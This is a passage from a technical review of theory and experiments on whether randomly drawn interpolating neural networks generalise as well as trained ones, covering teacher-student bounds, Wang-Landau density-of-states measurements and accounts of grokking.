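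The second was a convex program, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is a global one. It finds the vector with the highest average training score among those that classify every training example correctly. In the mixture, the direction with the highest average score is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is also the direction of the posterior average. At a load of 0.1, this sum misclassifies only about one training example in 2,200, so requiring a perfect fit lowers the average score very little.

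Both algorithms fitted all the examples in every run and came closer to the true direction than a typical solution at every load and under both data models. The posterior average came closest of all, but the measure favours it because Chen and El Alaoui plot the squared distance to the true direction and leave the posterior average shorter than the other vectors. At a load of 0.1 in the mixture, its squared distance is 0.91, compared with 1.85 for the typical solution. Rescaling the posterior average to unit length would raise its squared distance to 1.40 without changing its answers.

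The theorem holds for loads below a limit that depends on the signal strength and, when the margin is positive, on the margin too. Chen and El Alaoui give no number for this limit, so some of the simulated loads may exceed it. For those loads, the curve for typical solutions is an unproved prediction.

More data closes the gap in test error between solutions, because each new example shrinks the solution set. Earlier bounds by Andrea Montanari, Yiqiao Zhong and Kangjie Zhou on the best and the worst interpolating solution approach each other as the load rises. Once all the solutions are similar, an algorithm's choice among them hardly matters. This is consistent with SGD's shrinking lead over random draws in the networks that Pakman and colleagues studied.

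### Concentration without abundance

The theorem confirms the conjecture of Theisen and colleagues that test errors concentrate, but not their claim that good classifiers are abundant. That claim assumes that all pairs of examples have the same positive correlation ρ, and both the claim and the assumption fail when the signal is weak. In the mixture, the inner product of two inputs, each multiplied by its label, is λ plus or minus about √N. At λ = 1 and N = 3,000 this is 1 ± 55, so almost half of the correlations are negative. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the assumption can hold only if the distance between the two clouds grows with the dimension.

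The 2020 formula for the typical error, (1 − ρ)/(Pρ), is still useful. It becomes 1/(αλ) when ρ is the average correlation in the mixture, λ/(N + λ). The table compares this result with solutions of the exact equations at a load of 0.1 and a margin of 0.

| Signal strength λ | Typical solution's error | 2020 formula | Error of the average of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | above 100%, so meaningless | 38% |
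| 25 | 20% | 40% | about 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1% | practically zero |

As the signal gets stronger, the gap between typical and best solutions first widens. At λ = 25, one of the two signal strengths Theisen and colleagues used for their synthetic data, a typical solution misclassifies a fifth of new examples although nearly perfect solutions exist. With a strong enough signal, typical solutions also become good, and the 2020 formula becomes accurate. The low errors of typical solutions in their experiments with real images are consistent with this if such images carry a strong signal.

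### Labels from a narrower network

In the linear models, the student has as many weights as the unknown direction has components. A deep network can be much larger than the rule it has to learn. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, considered a student whose weights each take one of Q values, including zero, and counted all weight settings equally. A teacher with the same depth but narrower layers supplies the labels, without errors. With p again the probability that random weights compute the correct function, a random interpolating solution has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

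(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

With slightly more examples, solutions with a test error above ε also make up only a small share of the volume of solutions for nearly every training set. This share shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

In a standard network, the student switches off a surplus neuron only if all its connections to active neurons are zero. If each neuron also has a scaling factor that multiplies its weighted input, setting that factor and the neuron's bias to zero is enough, so p is larger. Suppose a student has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, its teacher has hidden layers of 20 neurons, and Q = 4. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error below 10% with 95% probability.

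| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Counting all the student's weights | 15 million |
| Narrow teacher, standard student | 320,000 |
| Narrow teacher, student with scaling factors | 89,000 |

The student has about 1.1 million weights, so 89,000 examples amount to a load of only 0.08. Yet a typical solution here is at least 90% accurate, whereas a typical linear classifier at a load of 0.1 and λ = 1 is barely better than chance. Typical solutions generalise in the deep network because the teacher has few weights, so there are about 37 examples per teacher weight, compared with 0.1 for the linear classifier.

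Nobody knows whether suitable teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the performance of ResNet-50, an image classifier with an error of about 25% on ImageNet. The teacher could have only 5% as many channels in each layer as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 weights. Narrowness also restricts a fully connected teacher, because if its first hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs, its output cannot change along some input directions.

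Buzaglo and colleagues extended the argument to two-layer networks with continuous weights by assuming that no training input lies too close to a boundary where one of the teacher's neurons, or its output, changes sign. On normally distributed inputs, the smallest such distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

Madhow and Wang removed the limit on depth. They draw the weights of a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly from a bounded interval and require it to match the labels to within a small tolerance. If a teacher network of width w and depth d can produce the labels, the typical error is at most of order wdWD/P, up to logarithmic factors. The factor d appears because each of the teacher's weights has to be varied slightly, and small changes can build up from layer to layer. A version of the theorem covers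 rules that no ReLU network reproduces exactly, such as a jump from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary, for which it gives an error of order WD/P.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) concerns a stronger result, a test error of exactly zero. The theorem covers any distribution over the solutions that has a density relative to the uniform one. In the simple case of noise-free linear regression, N linearly independent examples determine the N weights, so every solution equals the teacher.

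### When some labels are wrong

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) calculated how much fitting wrong labels exactly harms a network's predictions on new inputs. The networks have binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, and neurons that output 0 or 1, and the paper counts all parameter settings equally. Each label from the teacher is flipped with probability ε, independently of the input.

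A typical interpolating solution then has an error close to 2ε(1 − ε) on new examples with equally noisy labels. At ε = 0.1 this is 18%, against 10% for the teacher. Measured against the correct labels, the solution's error is ε, the same as the error rate of the training labels. Harel and colleagues call this outcome tempered because it is neither optimal nor catastrophic. If the label errors may depend on the input, the guarantee is weaker, with an error bound of about 28% at ε = 0.1.

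The proof builds a small network that fits the noisy data. One part copies the teacher, another memorises which training labels are wrong, and two final layers combine them. The memorising part needs about as many binary weights as there are bits of information in the list of wrong labels, which is about 0.47 per example at ε = 0.1. Larger students contain this network many times over, because their scaling factors can switch off surplus neurons. This puts a lower limit on the share of weight space that fits the data.

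The conditions require the student to have at least 16 layers, and the layers that correspond to the teacher's must be wider than P^(3/4). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million examples require about 32,000 neurons per layer, or around 15 billion weights in total. The number of examples must far exceed the fourth power of the number of neurons in the teacher. Chen and El Alaoui note that this fourth power is roughly the square of the number of weights in the teacher, so the load is high relative to the teacher's size.

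Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to choose which labels to change, but their guarantee is much weaker. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is of order W times that fraction, where W is the width. At a width of 100 with 1% wrong labels, the bound is of order 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Where gradient descent is provably better

These guarantees show when a typical solution is good enough, but they do not compare it with a trained one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* compares the two for networks that learn a matrix as a product of weight matrices. The training data are a few linear measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, meaning one whose rows are all linear combinations of a few rows. The test error measures how far the product is from the unknown matrix in directions that the measurements do not cover.

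As the width k of the factors grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights at random and ignoring the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference between the two methods in the probability of a good result shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The entries of a wide random product become independent normal variables, so fitting the measured directions gives no information about the others. Random draws therefore do not favour low rank. The theorem covers activations that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, and networks with no activation.

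Gradient descent does have that preference. By an earlier theorem, gradient descent on a two-layer network without an activation, started from tiny random weights, recovers the matrix with probability approaching 1 as the width grows, provided the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Together, the two theorems are the first proof that typical solutions can be worse than trained ones in a neural-network model.

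Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is almost always close to a matrix of rank one, so if the target has rank one, guess and check fails with a probability of order 1/d at depth d. This helpful bias comes from the architecture and suits this particular target. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth up to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with a leaky ReLU activation.

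The width theorem holds the tolerated training error fixed, so it does not rule out good results if the tolerance shrinks as the width grows. Unlike the width theorem, the depth theorem rescales the weights to keep their product at a fixed size.

### Conditions of the theorems

| Source | Solutions counted | Source of the labels | Number of examples | Typical test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and El Alaoui | Linear classifiers, uniform on a sphere | One direction, fixed signal strength, noise | Load below a small limit with no stated value | A single value, near 50% if load and signal are low |
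| Buzaglo and colleagues | Deep networks, uniform over Q values per weight | Narrower teacher of equal depth, no errors | Above about ln(1/p)/ε | Below ε |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Two-layer networks, continuous weights | Narrower teacher, no input near its boundaries | Depends on the distance to the boundaries | Below ε |
| Madhow and Wang | ReLU networks, continuous weights in a bounded interval | Smaller ReLU network | Well above wdWD | At most of order wdWD/P |
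| Harel and colleagues | Binary networks with at least 16 layers, uniform | Small teacher, share ε flipped at random | Well above the student's neurons and the fourth power of the teacher's | About 2ε(1 − ε) |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, width | Products of wide random matrices | Low-rank matrix | Fixed as width grows | Same as ignoring the data |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, depth | Rescaled products of many normal matrices | Rank-one matrix | Enough to preserve the size of low-rank matrices | Proportional to the tolerated training error |

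## 2025 to 2026: measuring how many networks reach each test accuracy

The theorems on typical solutions cover linear classifiers, matrix products and networks whose labels come from a smaller network. For an ordinary network trained on images, researchers have to measure what fraction of solutions reach each test accuracy. Peleg and Hein did this by drawing weights at random, which takes too long with more than a few dozen training examples, except on the easiest tasks. Starting in 2025, two groups instead used Wang-Landau sampling, a method from physics that can count networks too rare for random draws to find.

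### How Wang-Landau sampling counts rare states

Fugao Wang and David Landau published the method in 2001 to compute the density of states of a physical system, which is the number of arrangements at each energy. For a neural network, the useful quantity is g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. Each pair (A, Q) is a cell in a table. For binary weights, Pakman and colleagues give these steps:

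1. Set every entry of the table to 1, choose a factor f of about 2.718, and start from any weight setting.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and find the cell (A′, Q′) of the new setting.
3. Accept the new setting with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the entry of the current cell by f, and add one visit to that cell in a separate histogram.
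5. When even the least-visited cell has at least 80% of the average number of visits, clear the histogram, replace f by its square root and continue from step 2.

They stopped when the logarithm of f had fallen from 1 to 2^(−17), which takes 17 reductions.

If the table is correct, the walk is at any given setting with probability proportional to 1/g. A cell contains g settings, so the walk visits all cells equally often. If an entry is too low, the walk visits that cell too often, and step 4 raises the entry. Large values of f give a rough table quickly, and small ones refine it. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) explains that the updates also push the walk away from regions it has already visited. It applied the method to binary networks but sorted them only by training error, so its counts do not separate good solutions from over-fitted ones.

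A row of 100 coins illustrates why the method can reach rare states. Only one of the 2^100 arrangements has all heads, so someone who tossed the whole row a billion times a second would need about 40 trillion years to see it. A Wang-Landau walk instead flips one coin at a time and builds a table of how many arrangements have each number of heads. Once the table is accurate, a walk at 99 heads picks the last tail with probability 1/100 and always accepts the flip. From 100 heads, every flip leads back to 99, and the walk accepts it with probability 1/100, because there are 100 arrangements with 99 heads and only one with 100. The two moves balance, and the walk takes about 40,000 flips on average to get from 50 heads to 100. It gets there in small steps instead of having to get every coin right at once, and multiplying the ratios between neighbouring counts gives the relative number of arrangements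 at each end.

The method gives the counts only up to a common factor unless the walk covers the whole table, but their ratios are enough to find the most common test accuracy. The walk uses the test labels, so it is a way to measure networks, not to train them.

### High-entropy networks against trained ones

With continuous weights, g is a volume instead of a number. Changing one weight at a time is slow, because each change requires running the whole network again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used single-weight changes only for their smallest networks. For larger ones, they treated the weights as particles that all move at each step, and used the slope of the estimated entropy as a force to push the network away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy it had already visited often. Test accuracy changes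 in jumps and so has no slope, so they used a smooth approximation to it.

The continuous weight space has infinite volume, so they restricted each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width of the network. At equal training loss, they then compared networks with the most common test performance within these limits to networks that SGD produced in 40 to 200 runs. The table gives the main results.

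| Task | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of points on spirals | 40 | 116 | 0.34 | Clearly better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | 0.11 | Clearly better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | 0.69 | 76% accurate against 68%, at a loss of 0.04 |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | 0.06 | Clearly better |
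| Electronic property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | 0.01 | Slightly better or equal |

The fourth network was a small ten-layer residual network. The fifth was the last part of a language model that had already been trained on about five million chemical formulas written as text. Yang and colleagues kept the rest of the model fixed.

On the spirals, the typical network's test accuracy was at chance when the training loss was high. It rose quickly once the loss fell below about 0.6 and levelled off at a loss of about 0.05. Randomly chosen weights therefore typically predicted well only when they were also required to fit the training data.

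Yang and colleagues checked the digit result without Wang-Landau sampling. They ran an ordinary simulation of moving particles at a low temperature, using the training loss as the energy, and test accuracy slowly rose towards 76%. Accuracy also rose over time among moments with a loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the falling loss does not explain the whole improvement.

They call the typical networks' higher test accuracy the high-entropy advantage, and see it as a reason training finds good solutions without explicit restrictions on the weights. On this account, good solutions fill most of the low-loss region, as the volume hypothesis states, and SGD finds slightly worse solutions than a random draw from that region would.

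The advantage shrank as the networks grew wider. In a task of predicting a number for each of 250 points on a plane, it faded from a width of 30 and had disappeared at 1,000, or about a million weights. It had almost disappeared at a width of 100 on house prices and at 50 on the polymers. Yang and colleagues expected some dependence on width, because infinitely wide networks follow the simple kernel formula.

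### The baselines and the range of weights

The size of the advantage depends on how well SGD did. Yang and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size. The best batch size was the smallest they tried for the digits and for three of the four widths on house prices, so even smaller batches might have done better. SGD did so badly on the task with 250 points that they replaced it with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. However, when several networks reached the same training loss during tuning, Yang and colleagues kept the one with the lowest test loss, which favours SGD.

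Narrow networks are also harder to train. Earlier tests had found glass-like dynamics in under-parameterised networks, and a network with 362 weights learning 250 images may show some of the same behaviour. Part of the advantage may therefore reflect SGD getting stuck in small networks, which would explain why the advantage fades with width.

The box also affects which solutions are counted. To reach a training loss of 0.04, a network must do more than classify correctly. It must assign the right class a probability of about 96% on average. The box limits how far larger weights can lower the loss, so a low loss requires a combination of weights that separates the classes well. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a subset of the interpolating solutions, roughly those with a large margin for the size of their weights. In binary perceptrons such solutions have many neighbours, and in several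 models they generalise better than the typical interpolating solution. Yang and colleagues report that changing the box's range within reason did not alter the results qualitatively.

The measurements have limits. The digit test set has 250 images, so the gap of eight percentage points amounts to 20 images. *Dynamical traps in Wang-Landau sampling of continuous systems* (2015) describes growing evidence that the method can become slow or trapped in systems with continuous variables, although it avoids ordinary energy barriers. The independent simulation addresses this concern for the digits. For the residual network, the computation required limited the run to 30 million steps.

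### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues counted every network that classifies all the training images correctly, whatever its loss. Their networks had binary weights, so they did not need to restrict the weights to a box. The base network had one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 weights. They also tested a deeper network and one with twice as many weights. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from all ten classes, and tested on 10,000. The base network therefore had at most about 0.008 training images per weight.

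To save time, they restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range around the most common value. Four or six walks, each running on its own graphics processor, covered overlapping parts of this range, and neighbouring walks occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run still took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

The table shows their results for the base network. The typical accuracy is the one that the most interpolating solutions have. The last column is the typical test error divided by the test error after gradient descent.

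| Data | Training images | Typical accuracy | After gradient descent | Lead of gradient descent | Ratio of test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points | 1.6 |
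| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points | 1.4 |

Across both data sets, the three networks and the three training-set sizes, networks trained by gradient descent beat the typical solution in all 18 cases, by at least 5.4 points. Their lead generally narrowed with more data, but there were exceptions. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points between 30 and 300 training images and then rose to 12.6 at 600.

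Whether training loses its advantage as data accumulate also depends on how one measures it. The difference in accuracy has to shrink eventually, because both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the typical solution of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so training became more important by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio of errors fell.

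Gradient descent on the whole training set did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so the advantage of training does not seem to come from the noise of small batches. Both methods kept a continuous copy of each weight and used only its sign in the network, which is a standard way to train binary weights.

The distribution of test accuracy among the interpolating solutions became narrower as the training set grew, for every network and both data sets. Theisen and colleagues had conjectured this concentration, and Chen and El Alaoui had proved it for linear classifiers. In five of the six comparisons, typical solutions were also more accurate in wider networks, by up to 2.4 points. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width hardly affected the accuracy of random draws. Pakman and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the choice of networks and data.

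### Dataset size as the reconciliation

Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions were much worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found them as good or better. Pakman and colleagues propose that each finding holds for a different amount of training data. With few examples, the interpolating solutions vary widely in quality, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, nearly all of them have similar test accuracy, so the typical solution comes close to the trained one. Their experiments cover the range of data sizes between the two earlier studies, and Mingard and colleagues' result with 10,000 images also fits the trend.

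Two of the measurements, however, use almost the same amount of data and give opposite results. With 250 digits, Yang and colleagues found that the typical network was eight points better than SGD. With 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found that it was almost 12 points worse than SGD and 17 points worse than gradient descent. The number of examples cannot by itself explain the difference.

The load differs far more between these two experiments. Yang and colleagues' digit network had 0.69 images per weight, and Pakman and colleagues' base network had 0.004. A higher load leaves fewer solutions to choose from, and the high-entropy advantage shrinks with width, as expected if load were the controlling variable. But load does not explain everything either. In Yang and colleagues' widest network, with 250 data points and a million weights (a load of 0.00025), typical and trained networks performed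 equally well. Pakman and colleagues' wider network had almost the same load with 30 images, about 0.0002, yet gradient descent beat typical networks by about 28 percentage points.

The two groups also counted different sets: one counted networks with a low loss inside a box, which favours large margins, and the other counted all networks without training errors. They used different kinds of weights too. In the binary perceptron, typical solutions are isolated and algorithms find rare clusters of better ones, and something similar may happen in binary networks with several layers. No one has tested this by measuring the surroundings of the solutions in Pakman and colleagues' networks. With continuous weights, typical and accessible solutions may differ less.

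The experiments are also small. The largest training set is 1% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, and the typical solution did not catch up in any run. Predicting that it would catch up with more data requires assuming that the gap keeps closing, and the error ratios on MNIST do not support that assumption. Varying the number of examples, the number of weights and the kind of weights separately could distinguish between these explanations.

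### Grokking as slow relaxation

In some tasks a network's test accuracy stays low long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, then rises sharply. Researchers call this grokking and first reported it in small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained on arithmetic with remainders. The network fits every training example both before and after the rise, so grokking moves it from over-fitted solutions to ones that generalise. The density of states can show which kind is more common.

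Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, mapped this density for a one-layer transformer with hundreds of thousands of weights. The network had to give the remainder when x + y, x² + y or x³ + xy² + y is divided by 67, for whole numbers x and y below 67. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs formed the training set. They used Yang and colleagues' method. Each million steps took about 100 GPU hours, and the map for the first task took about 6,000.

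On the first two tasks, ordinary training followed an L-shaped path on the map. The loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then test accuracy rose at almost constant loss. The entropy did not dip during this rise. A dip would have meant that the network had to pass through rare weight settings, an entropy barrier. At low loss, the networks that fill most of the volume generalised well, and their test accuracy changed smoothly with the loss. On the third task, which training could not learn, the typical low-loss network did not generalise either.

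Zhang and colleagues compare this to the slow relaxation of a glass after sudden cooling. In their analogy, training lowers the loss so fast that the network first lands among the rare memorising solutions, then drifts towards the much larger volume of good solutions. There is no barrier to cross, but the drift is slow because the gradients are tiny once the loss is low.

Two further experiments support this account. When they held the total length of the weight vector at 30, a known way to suppress grokking, the training path stayed close to the typical networks throughout. They also built an optimiser, WanD, that uses the Wang-Landau rule on the training loss alone. On the addition task, WanD and the standard optimiser AdamW both reached good test accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but WanD had almost no delay between training and test accuracy. Its weight vector grew to a length of about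 175. A popular explanation attributes grokking to the weights gradually shrinking into a suitable range, but this result shows that generalisation does not require this shrinking. WanD is sensitive to its settings, becomes unstable near generalisation and has been tried only on arithmetic.

High-entropy solutions may also be more robust to further training. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned modular arithmetic were then trained to memorise new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

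### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, had reached a different conclusion. They studied how the equilibrium Gibbs distribution changes with the number of examples, the noise and the width. In one model, the teacher's output depends on a single direction in the input and has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. They tracked the overlap between one hidden unit's weights and the teacher's direction.

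With few examples or strong noise, every hidden unit's overlap with the teacher fluctuates around zero. At a critical point, two new states with overlaps near +1 and −1 become as probable as the old one. The new states are separated from the old state, so the transition is first-order. Some units then jump to the new states, and Rubin and colleagues compare them to water droplets condensing from vapour. Each conversion reduces the remaining error and so weakens the pull on the other units, just as condensation lowers the pressure that drives it. The two phases therefore coexist over a range of conditions, and with still more data all the units align with the teacher.

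They tested the theory on networks with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As predicted, the network began to learn the cubic part at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the change became sharper as they scaled up the network and the data. An infinitely wide network would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part. For a second model, which performs modular addition, the theory predicts that the error falls by 30% within a narrow range of noise levels.

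Zhang and colleagues say their measurements overturn this account, but the two studies describe different things. Rubin and colleagues' theory describes equilibrium, so it has no delay in time. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues show separately that the effect on the hidden units persists with finite training sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement.

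An entropy map is also limited because it sorts networks only by training loss and test accuracy, so two networks with the same values share a cell even if a ridge of high loss separates them. The map could therefore miss a barrier that involves the overlap of individual hidden units. The smooth rise in entropy shows that there is no barrier in training loss or test accuracy, but there might be one in other quantities.

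A more recent version of the transition account predicts how long grokking takes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a penalty on large weights creates several long-lived states with barriers between them, and that grokking happens when noise in SGD pushes the network over a barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time should then grow in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the wait is 1,000 steps with batches of 32 examples, it should be about a million with batches of 64 at the same learning rate, ignoring constant factors. The wait would probably grow much less if the network were drifting slowly with no barrier to cross. The argument comes from a simplified, solvable model, and its predictions have not yet been tested on the usual grokking tasks.

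Delay alone does not favour either account. With a small penalty on the squared weights, gradient descent first reaches an interpolating solution and then drifts slowly along the low-loss valley towards shorter weight vectors, without a barrier or glassy dynamics. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that neither a sharp change nor slow dynamics determines the order of a transition. It proposes repeating the measurement at several network sizes, ruling out a smooth change first, and only then testing whether the transition is first-order. Zhang and colleagues varied the network's width only when they held the length of the weight vector fixed, so their evidence against a barrier in freely trained networks comes from a single size for each task.
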